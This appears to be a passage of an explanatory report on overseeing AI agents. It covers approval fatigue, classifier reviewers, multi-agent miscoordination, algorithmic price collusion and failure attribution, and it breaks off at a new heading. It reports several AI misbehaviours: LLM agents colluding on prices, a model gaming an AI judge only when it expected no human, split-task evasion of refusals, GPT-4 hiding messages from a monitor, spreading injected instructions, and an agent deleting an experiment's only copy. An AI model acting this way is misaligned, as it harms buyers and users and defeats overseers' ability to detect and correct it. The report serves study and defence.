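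But they don't defend the way companies do this now. They argue that using agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Their remedies include building in pauses at important points, training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and preserving their skill at the job itself. To preserve that skill, the insurer could have its handlers settle some claims each week without the agent.

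Critics such as Green doubt that people can oversee agents effectively, even with help. They also worry that human approval can protect the company from blame better than it protects the driver. If the insurer pays €18,000 for a headlamp, it can cite the handler's logged approval as a human safeguard, even though its managers gave the handler only nine seconds to decide.

Experienced users treat approval as only one part of supervising an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, most of them at Microsoft. The developers also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Developers who rely on tests in this way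 would miss the hidden defects that Dissanayake and colleagues describe.

The critics are right about approval as most products offer it, but the evidence doesn't support giving up on it. People reject plans far more often than single commands, and they stop many more dangerous requests when they can see the facts. An insurer should therefore ask its claims handlers for few approvals and prepare each one well. Some approvals also have a purpose besides catching errors, since a person who has to refuse an injury claim can first listen to the claimant and be persuaded.

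The insurer can also measure whether its approvals work by occasionally planting a wrong request that can't take effect. If handlers stop 4 of 30 planted requests, the safeguard catches about 13% of that kind of error. Planted errors might also keep handlers more alert, given how quickly the programmers' attention faded after a visible failure. The insurer should tell handlers that it plants requests, and use the results to fix the process, not to punish individuals.

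### AI models as reviewers

Companies increasingly hand routine approvals to another AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reason as approval fatigue, where people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

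In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped only 6 that it allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, rather than 6. People and the classifier may have overlooked the same difficult cases.

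This is strong evidence that an AI reviewer recognises dangerous commands better than a tired person does. But it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation in his blog post, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't work, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

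The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. A classifier that can recognise a destructive command may not be able to tell whether a headlamp was cracked before the accident. If the insurer used the same model as agent and reviewer, both might misread the same photograph. The insurer would need to test the reviewer on old claims, just as it tests the agent.

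The result can also be hard to explain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner, who found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approval and opaque automated review. A driver who asks why nobody questioned the refusal of her claim won't learn much from hearing that a classifier allowed it. The insurer should at least record the rule the reviewer applied and the evidence it received.

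### Matching supervision to the type of agent

The experiments support supervising agents that act independently more closely, but not by adding approval prompts. The evidence is weakest for multi-agent systems, because nearly all the studies had one person supervising one agent.

| Type of agent | Supervision the evidence favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | Random rechecks of its output, by a handler who reads the documents before the agent's note | Mistakes stay in the file until somebody acts on them, and people who see a machine's answer first tend to follow it |
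| Workflow | A person approves the plan and the permissions; ordinary code checks the steps; a handler reviews some complete files | People scrutinise plans but approve single steps by reflex, and one step rarely shows what the whole process is doing |
| Decision-execution | Fixed limits and an AI reviewer for routine actions; a person approves refusals and actions that are large or hard to undo, with the facts and consequences on the screen | People catch more when requests are few and informative, and nobody can repair some of these mistakes afterwards |
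| Multi-agent | Limits on what the group can do in total, alarms, and a named person who can stop one agent or all of them; a person approves binding commitments | The harm may come from a combination of actions that no single request reveals, and messages between agents can outpace any reader |

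## How do groups of agents produce outcomes that none of them chose?

In 2011 the price of a biology textbook on Amazon rose to about $24 million, although no seller had picked that price. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention the case, in which two simple pricing programs kept responding to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.270589 times that. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

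0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27

At that rate, a $50 book reaches $24 million after about 55 rounds.

Sellers commonly undercut a rival slightly or charge more because they have a better reputation. Either rule gives a sensible price if the other seller's price stays fixed. The price grew exponentially only because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, which neither seller could have discovered by inspecting its own program.

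### One owner or many

The seven agents in Allianz's Project Nemo work as a team on spoiled food claims and have a single owner. Allianz writes their instructions, can read all their logs and can stop the whole team. If the weather checker and the fraud checker interfere with each other, Allianz can rewrite both.

Suppose a garage, an insurer and a driver each have their own agent, and the agents interact only to negotiate. Each owner can see the messages the agents exchange but not the other agents' instructions, and can switch off only their own agent. Nobody is in charge of the group unless someone runs the platform where the agents negotiate, as a stock exchange does for traders.

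Agents with the same owner can still have conflicting goals. If an insurer scores its fraud agent by the claims it stops and its service agent by the claims it closes within a day, the two will work against each other. Agents with different owners can also share a goal, as when two self-driving cars from rival companies both need to avoid a collision.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

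Hammond and colleagues therefore sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate in the first place:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | The agents choose actions that don't fit together |
| Conflict | Different, but partly overlapping | Cooperation | The agents end up worse off than they needed to be |
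| Collusion | Usually different, but partly overlapping | Competition | The agents cooperate at someone else's expense |

Hammond and colleagues ran a small driving experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The model is very old, but lack of skill didn't cause the failures, since each copy had correctly learned its own country's rule. An insurer's agents could fail in the same way if one reads a policy's start date of 04/03 as 4 March and another reads it as 3 April, so that the second treats a valid policy as not yet started.

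"Conflict" here means any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another, so it covers more than open hostility. For example, GovSim tested 15 language models in groups of agents that shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best model kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In such situations, when one agent takes too much, the others often respond by taking more.

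After a hailstorm, agents booking car repairs could create a shortage that none of them chose. Suppose 60 drivers need repairs and the local garages have 100 free slots. Each agent tries to serve its own driver by reserving three slots, so that the driver can choose between them later. The first 33 drivers then hold 99 slots, the next driver gets the last one, and 26 drivers get none, although there were enough slots for everyone.

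Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, except where agents have no time to communicate. Better models may make conflict and collusion worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and a more capable agent pursues its goals more effectively.

They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. The examples from the insurance claim are illustrative:

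| Risk factor | What it means | In the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Only the garage's agent knows what the headlamp cost |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the whole group | One wrong parts price spreads to every agent that copies it |
| Selection pressures | Training and customers favour certain behaviour | Drivers choose whichever agent haggles hardest |
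| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other and form feedback loops | Each side raises its demand because the other did |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make rigid ones | The insurer's agent can't prove that €1,500 is its final offer |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several narrow agents together settle claims that none could settle alone |
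| Multi-agent security | Attacks exploit the links between agents | A false instruction in an invoice travels from agent to agent |

They stress that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. Emergent agency is the most speculative factor, and they give no real example of it among advanced AI agents that poses an obvious risk.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented feedback loop among programs predates language models. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and then recovered most of it. According to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, published that September by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

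1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
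3. High-frequency traders don't hold large positions for long, so they began to sell too, often to each other. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. All this trading counted as volume, and the mutual fund's program sold in proportion to volume. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.
5. By 2:45:28 there were orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to rise.
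6. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where they had been at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

A simplified model shows why steps 3 and 4 were dangerous together. Suppose everyone else trades *B* contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract that the fund sells changes hands another *m* times among fast traders. The fund's sales per minute, *s*, then settle where

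*s* = 0.09 × (*B* + *s* × (1 + *m*)), so *s* = 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + *m*))

| Resales of each contract (*m*) | Fund's sales per minute, if *B* is 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 990 |
| 5 | About 1,960 |
| 8 | About 4,740 |
| 10 | 90,000 |

With 11 or more resales there is no stable rate, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts or buyers. (The figures for *B* and *m* are invented.) So the same program can sell at a slow, stable rate in one market and at a runaway rate in another, depending on what other people's programs do.

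Later research supports the view that no program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared E-mini trades on 6 May with those of the previous three days. High-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes the same way during the crash as before it. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had already made buyers scarce.

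Even so, not every rule in the chain was sensible. Programming a sale of billions of dollars' worth of contracts without regard to price is risky, and according to the joint report, the same fund had earlier taken more than five hours over a sale of that size. But correcting this program would not have removed the feedback loop, because another large seller could have set it off.

Knight Capital's failure involved only its own software, which the firm could in principle have stopped. In the flash crash, each firm could stop only its own part of the loop. The exchange, which could see all the orders, broke the loop by pausing trading for five seconds.

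### Collusion without an agreement

Competing sellers can keep prices high without communicating, and even without intending to. Suppose two garages in one town each let an agent set the price of a standard bumper repair every Monday. Each garage earns €1,000 a week if they compete and €1,600 if both charge more. A garage that undercuts the other's high price takes most of the customers and earns €2,400, but only until the other agent responds.

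Undercutting therefore brings in an extra €800 for a week. If the other agent then lowers its price for two weeks, the first garage loses 2 × €600 = €1,200 over those two weeks compared with leaving prices alone. An agent that only tries prices and keeps the most profitable one can learn from this not to undercut. Faster software strengthens the effect, because an agent that checks its rival's price every hour leaves the rival almost no time to profit from a lower one.

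Economists compare such results using the normalised profit gain:

gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The sellers' gain is 0 when they fully compete and 1 when they earn as much as if a single owner set all the prices. If each garage earns €1,600, but would earn €1,000 under full competition and €1,800 under a single owner, the gain is (1,600 − 1,000) / (1,800 − 1,000) = 0.75.

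The classic experiment is by Calvano and colleagues (2020). They simulated a *Bertrand* market, in which sellers choose prices and customers then decide where to buy, and let the same sellers meet over and over. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. The program keeps a score for every price it could charge after every combination of prices in the last round. After each round it updates the score of the price it chose:

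new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest score and sometimes tries another at random. Nothing in the program refers to collusion, and it cannot send messages.

With two sellers, the profit gain was mostly between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. Other economists are less sure how general the result is. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that some of these patterns come from programs that haven't explored enough prices, rather than from sophisticated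 coordination.

These programs were also impractical. They need long training, and a garage can't test prices for hundreds of thousands of weeks. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists the long training as one barrier to using them in real markets, and the other is that competitors may be able to exploit them.

A language model does not need the long training, because the text it learned from already covers competitors and price wars. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports what it describes as the first experiment on collusion among pricing agents based on these models. The agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, apparently in part to avoid a price war. Small, innocent-looking changes to the wording of their instructions could raise prices further. A garage owner could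 therefore raise prices across a town by rewriting a sentence about long-term profit, and never learn that this was the cause.

### Rules that agents can ignore and rules that cost them money

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), two agents each ran a firm that could make two products, and each firm had lower costs for a different one. Without instructions to collude or any direct communication, the agents divided the market, and each specialised in the product it made more cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built on this work by testing whether telling agents not to collude would stop them from colluding. They used a *Cournot* market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price.

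The 2026 study used three smaller models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), either paired with themselves or with each other. It compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- *Ungoverned*: the agents simply maximised profit.
- *Constitutional*: their instructions also included a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market.
- *Institutional*: a separate program watched the market and enforced published rules.

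The published rules were a *governance graph*, a map of the states a firm could be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm started as active and could be warned, fined or suspended, and good behaviour let it move back. An ordinary program, without a language model, checked for signs such as one firm dominating a product. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%, and a suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds. The program never changed an agent's decision, but it showed both agents their current status every round.

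The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe):

| Condition | Average grade | Runs graded 3 or 4 | Runs graded 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Constitutional | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Institutional | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

The written ban barely helped, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents did worse with it (3.60, compared with 2.93 without). The enforced rules lowered the average grade for all six pairings. Pairing different models did not reliably prevent collusion, so a market isn't safe just because its sellers use models from different AI companies.

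Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition for deterrence. If colluding earns an extra Δπ per round, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *S* is the expected penalty, then collusion doesn't pay when

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

Each of the two garages earns an extra €600 a week from high prices. If an inspector catches them one week in four, the penalty for each garage has to be at least €2,400 to cancel that gain. With no inspector, the chance of being caught is zero, so a written ban works only if the model follows it without the threat of a penalty.

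The experiment is good evidence that these agents respond to penalties much more than to a prohibition. It is weaker evidence that buyers are better off, because the grade depends only on how specialised the firms are and how concentrated each product's market is, compared with normal competition. Prices don't enter into it. Lin and colleagues' market shows how much this matters. There the price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity, and a unit costs a firm 40 or 50 to make. Working through four cases gives:

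| What each firm makes (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (normal competition) | 63.33 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (a perfect division of the market) | 70.00 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 37.3 and 21.3 (both firms cut everything by a fifth) | 70.67 | 1,586 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near 80 and 5. This outcome gets the worst grade, even though buyers pay less than under normal competition. If both firms instead quietly cut their output by a fifth, buyers pay the most, but the grade is 0.

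The code's decision to issue fines was based partly on the same signs that determined the grade, so the agents may have learned to look less specialised without competing much harder. Their profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. A regulator who copied the idea would want to measure prices as well.

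### Do real markets behave like this?

These simple laboratory markets have two sellers, steady demand and no newcomers, and the agents can see exactly what happened in the last round. A real garage has a dozen competitors, customers who haggle and a new rival down the road. Collusion is harder with more sellers, and the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' simulations fell as they added firms. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on AI collusion is either speculative or based on simple settings.

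Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from petrol stations in Germany, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. A 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe, found that profit margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors. In places with just two stations, margins rose by 28% when both used the software but didn't change when only one did. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter too, so the pattern looks more like weaker competition. However, the researchers couldn't observe which stations had the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

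Hammond and colleagues also cite a study that found algorithmic collusion among sellers on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. Both studies make it hard to dismiss the laboratory results as artificial, but because they involved older pricing software, they don't show how often agents built on language models would collude or how much prices would rise. The risk of collusion is probably greatest where there are few sellers, prices are public and software can change them at any moment. Petrol stations fit that description better than garages, where repairs vary from car to car.

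### Why teams with one owner fail

An insurer that owns all its agents has no reason to fear collusion on price. Its team can still fail, often for duller reasons. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise it, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Here is how each group might look in the driver's claim:

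- *Specification and system design*: the insurer never told the planner what counts as a finished claim, or gave two agents the same job.
- *Misalignment between agents*: the photo checker finds that the headlamp was already cracked before the accident, but doesn't pass this on to the agent that calculates the payment.
- *Verification and termination*: the checking agent confirms that all the documents are there, but not that they concern the right car. Or the team stops before anyone has checked.

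Only misalignment between agents requires a group. A single agent can also receive a vague task or stop too early, so adding agents won't fix those faults. A better model won't fix them either if the instructions omit what the insurer wants.

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined in 2026, agents usually ignored evidence of an earlier error, which suggests that the problems between agents persist in newer systems. An insurer could assign one agent to stop the work when two entries in the file conflict.

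A 2025 study by Reid and colleagues, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also summarise, adds two problems that are easy to miss. One is *conformity bias*, where agents go along with the group's view against the evidence. If three agents have already written that a claim looks fraudulent, the fourth may agree without looking at the photographs. The other is *monoculture collapse*, where agents built on the same model make the same mistakes and fail together.

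Some arithmetic shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose one checker gets 10% of invoices wrong, and the insurer has three checkers vote. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that 6% of invoices confuse every copy of the model, and each checker's other mistakes are unrelated. Each checker is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong on about 6.5% of invoices, so paying for three checkers instead of one spares the insurer only just over a third of the errors. The checkers also vote unanimously for the wrong answer on the confusing invoices, which looks like strong confirmation.

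### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. If the two booksellers had tested their pricing programs on a thousand fixed competitor prices, both would have passed, because the fault appears only when one program's output becomes the other's input.

An agent can also behave differently depending on whether it is dealing with a person or another AI. Hammond and colleagues trained a small, old model on documents that described how to trick language models, then had it write film reviews that should get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the score in 4% of cases when the judge was another language model, but never when it had been led to expect a human judge. An insurer that tested its agent only with human reviewers would have missed this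 behavior, which could then appear once an AI reviewer replaced them.

Agents that are safe separately can be dangerous together. In a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, also described by Hammond and colleagues, a capable model refused harmful requests, while a weaker model would comply but lacked the skill. Asked separately to produce vulnerable code, each succeeded less than 3% of the time, so either developer could truthfully report that its own model had passed the test. When a person gave the capable model the difficult parts of the job, which looked harmless, and the weaker model the easy but harmful parts, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

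A loss of information that is acceptable in one agent can become serious when several agents work in a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions could still be answered from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was roughly 6% per rewrite, which a tester might well accept. If seven agents in turn summarise the driver's account of her accident, little of it may reach the agent that makes the decision.

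Attacks can spread through a group much faster than mistakes do. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single manipulated image set off harmful instructions that the agents passed on in ordinary conversation. If the number of affected agents doubles every round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. Testing one agent could show that the image works on it, but not how far the instructions would spread.

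The obvious remedy is to test the agents as a group, which mostly takes effort when they all have one owner. The insurer can run the whole team on old claims, feed one agent a wrong figure and see whether another catches it. It can also replace one agent with a hostile or broken version and measure how much damage the others allow. Reid and colleagues recommend combining evidence from several sources, including simulations, observation of the system in use and deliberate attacks.

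When agents have many owners, no one can assemble the group in advance. The insurer doesn't have the driver's agent and can't know which of dozens of products she will use. Competing developers could test their agents against each other, but Hammond and colleagues expect worries about trade secrets to hinder this and suggest governments could help arrange it. The test results would also go out of date quickly. If five companies in a market each update their agents once a month, at different times, the group changes 60 times a year.

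Testing against a varied set of stand-ins is a reasonable compromise. The insurer could have its negotiating agent bargain with agents built on several models, some stubborn, some dishonest and some identical to itself. The insurer would learn a lot about its own agent, but not what will happen when thousands of drivers' agents discover the same weakness in the same week. It still needs limits that work even when its predictions are wrong, such as a cap on hourly payouts, and somebody with the power to pause the negotiations.

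Inspectors can miss these outcomes if they only read the agents' messages. The two garages' agents never send any, and agents that do can hide information in them. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 hid a message to another model in innocent-looking text, and an equally capable monitor failed to notice, 26% of the time. Stronger models did this better than weaker ones. Inspectors should therefore watch results, such as prices and refusals, as well as conversations.

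### When a group does better than one agent

Hammond and colleagues give three reasons for an owner to use several agents: parts of the task may have to be done separately and at the same time, the whole task may be too complex for one agent, or the owner may want the other agents to carry on if one fails. Storm claims fit the first reason well, because one agent can check the policy while another looks up the weather, and neither needs the other's answer. The case for several agents is much weaker in a long negotiation with one garage, where every step depends on the one before and information could be lost at each handover.

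A second agent is most useful when it can notice what the first one can't. A checker that uses a different model, or reads the original invoice instead of the first agent's summary, is less likely to repeat the same mistake. In the voting example, if the insurer found checkers that were all confused by only 2% of invoices instead of 6%, the majority would be wrong on about 3.9% instead of 6.5%, even though no checker was more accurate.

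Splitting a job among agents can also make it safer, even if the group is no more accurate than one agent would be. In the quarantine described earlier, for example, the agent that reads outside emails has no access to payments.

More agents also mean more connections to check. Seven agents that can all talk to each other form 21 pairs, but only six if one of them is a planner and the others talk only to it. The simpler arrangement is easier to test and to understand afterwards, although a mistake by the planner can mislead all the other agents.

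A group of agents should be compared with a single agent on the same budget, because a group often does better simply by spending more. If three checkers cost as much as one checker that reads each invoice three times as carefully, the insurer should test both on the same past claims. It should count severe errors separately, since a team that makes fewer mistakes on average may still have members who all approve the same €18,000 headlamp.

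## Who is responsible for an outcome that no single agent caused?

When a group of agents does harm, the questions of which agents caused it, who deserves the blame and who must pay can have different answers. Suppose an insurer's photo-checking agent wrongly reports that a driver's headlamp was cracked before the accident, and another agent refuses her claim. The photo checker's error caused the refusal, a manager who skipped its tests may deserve the blame, and the insurer owes the money. Wright (2001), in *Once More Into the Bramble Bush*, complained that courts, lawyers and academics keep confusing the factual question of causation with the questions of who did wrong and how far their responsibility extends.

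Confusion about which agent made a mistake matters less when all the agents have one owner. An insurer, for example, has to pay no matter which of its agents was at fault. The confusion matters much more when each agent has a different owner, because each owner can blame the others.

### Three sellers and one market

Suppose three firms each have a trading agent, and each agent sells 40 units of the same share in one morning. The market can absorb 70 units before the price collapses. Together the agents sell 120, so the price collapses.

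The usual legal test for causation is the *but-for* test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm without the defendant's action. If the first agent had sold nothing, the other two would still have sold 80 units and the price would still have collapsed. The same is true of the second and third agents. Under this test, none of the three caused the collapse, even though nothing else caused it.

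Another test asks whether an action was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS for short. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to a 1985 article by Richard Wright, who built on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. It works like this:

1. Find a set of sales that is enough to cause the collapse. The first and second agents' sales come to 80, which is enough.
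2. Take the first agent out of that set. The remaining 40 units aren't enough.
3. The first agent was therefore necessary to a sufficient set, so it was a cause.

The second agent is a cause for the same reason, and so is the third, which can be paired with either of the others. All three agents therefore caused the collapse under the NESS test, although none of them did under the but-for test.

The second answer seems clearly better here, and courts tend to reach it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English and American law imposes liability when a harm has three or more factors, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, gives the example of three people who each carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. Any two of them would have pushed it over, and the Institute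 counts all three as causes. In an older case, the court treated a railway company's fire as a cause of damage even though a second fire would have done all of it anyway, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* explains.

The law isn't uniform, though. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021) reported that the highest court in Massachusetts decided that the but-for test is right for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that looser tests may make people liable whose conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it. Each of the three sellers fits that description. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly accept it once they know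 about it, but Wright invented the test, so he is not a neutral source.

Weigand's worry is more persuasive when the contributions are unequal:

| Sales | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| A and B sell 40 each | Both | Both |
| A, B and C sell 40 each | Nobody | All three |
| A sells 80, B sells 5 | A | A, and perhaps B |
| A and B sell 40 each, and C sells 40 five minutes after the collapse | Nobody, if a slightly later collapse counts as the same harm | A and B |

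In the third row, B's 5 units are a cause only if the test allows a set that includes just part of A's sales, such as 66 units, which B's 5 bring to 71. On that reading, almost anyone who sold anything helped cause the crash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts always hold the large contributor liable in such cases but are inconsistent about the small one. The result in the last row depends entirely on the order of events, so the firms' clocks have to agree.

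Both tests also assume that an investigator can remove one agent and leave the rest unchanged, but agents react to each other. If the first agent had sold nothing, the price would have been higher, and the second might have sold 20 units instead of 40. The total would then have been 60, the market would have held, and the first agent would be a but-for cause after all. An investigator can find out only by running the other agents again without the first, and agents built on language models may behave differently on each run.

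### Finding the faulty agent in a log

Often one agent in a group did make the decisive mistake, but it is hard to tell which one. Researchers call identifying that agent and its mistake *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models can do this by reading the logs. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours naming the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

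The best methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. A model that read the whole log at once was better at identifying the agent, while one that read a step at a time was better at finding the step. In the longest logs, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Newer methods are better at tracing how a failure arose. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the final failure to find which agent used whose information. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) check each handover to see whether the receiving agent used the information correctly. In their example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread Braintree as Quincy, and the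 error ended up in the final answer. An agent that accurately passes on a wrong answer has made a different mistake from the agent that introduced the error, or perhaps no mistake.

| Study | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | Who&When | 54% | 14% |
| *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, October 2026 | Who&When | 69% | 45% |
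| Guo and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When | 64% | 47% |

(The last two rows are averages over the two parts of the dataset, weighted by size.) The improvement in finding the step is large, but the best methods still get it wrong more than half the time. Newer language models aren't necessarily better at this. The backwards-tracing method worked best with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and worse with three newer open models.

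Better records also make failures easier to attribute. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete logs, including the instructions and messages that each agent had received. Attribution based on little more than the agents' outputs found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the complete logs, these figures rose to 66% and 30%. Rerunning the system from a suspect step raised the figure for steps to 33%. An insurer that stores only its agents' final notes therefore discards much of the evidence it would need in a dispute.

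Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers that were marked wrong because the benchmark accepts only one answer per log. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the failing steps in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code.

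The choice of definition can also change which agent is blamed. Suppose the insurer has a checking agent to compare the photo checker's report with the photographs, and it misses the mistake about the headlamp. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed, which is the photo checker's. Chen and colleagues treat a mistake as recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching it, so they would name the checking agent. Both answers are sensible, and an engineer might repair either agent, but if two companies supplied them, the definition could decide which company gets sued.

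High scores also need some scepticism. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. A simple program that read the reasoning in each step on its own found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the systems, because it recognised the style of planted errors. On another benchmark, blaming every agent scored about as well as GPT-4.1 on a lenient measure (49% and 50%), though it named exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of cases.

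As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, Who&When Pro adds one error to a successful run and keeps the result only if the task then fails. Planting errors this way has a deeper limitation, because every failure it produces has a single but-for cause. Zhang and colleagues' definition also excludes failures without such a cause. Correcting any one of the three sellers would leave the market broken, so the method would find nothing. These studies therefore measure how well software finds a culprit when there is one, but not how well it recognises that no single agent caused the failure.

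Failure attribution is most useful for repairs. Zhang and colleagues found that even weak methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures across many runs, so an insurer could use them to decide which agent to fix first. Using them to decide a single lawsuit would be unfair. The research also mostly starts from failed tasks, so it can miss harm in runs scored as successful. Rahman and colleagues describe one such run in which the agent deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free up disk space.

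### Blame when nobody could predict the result

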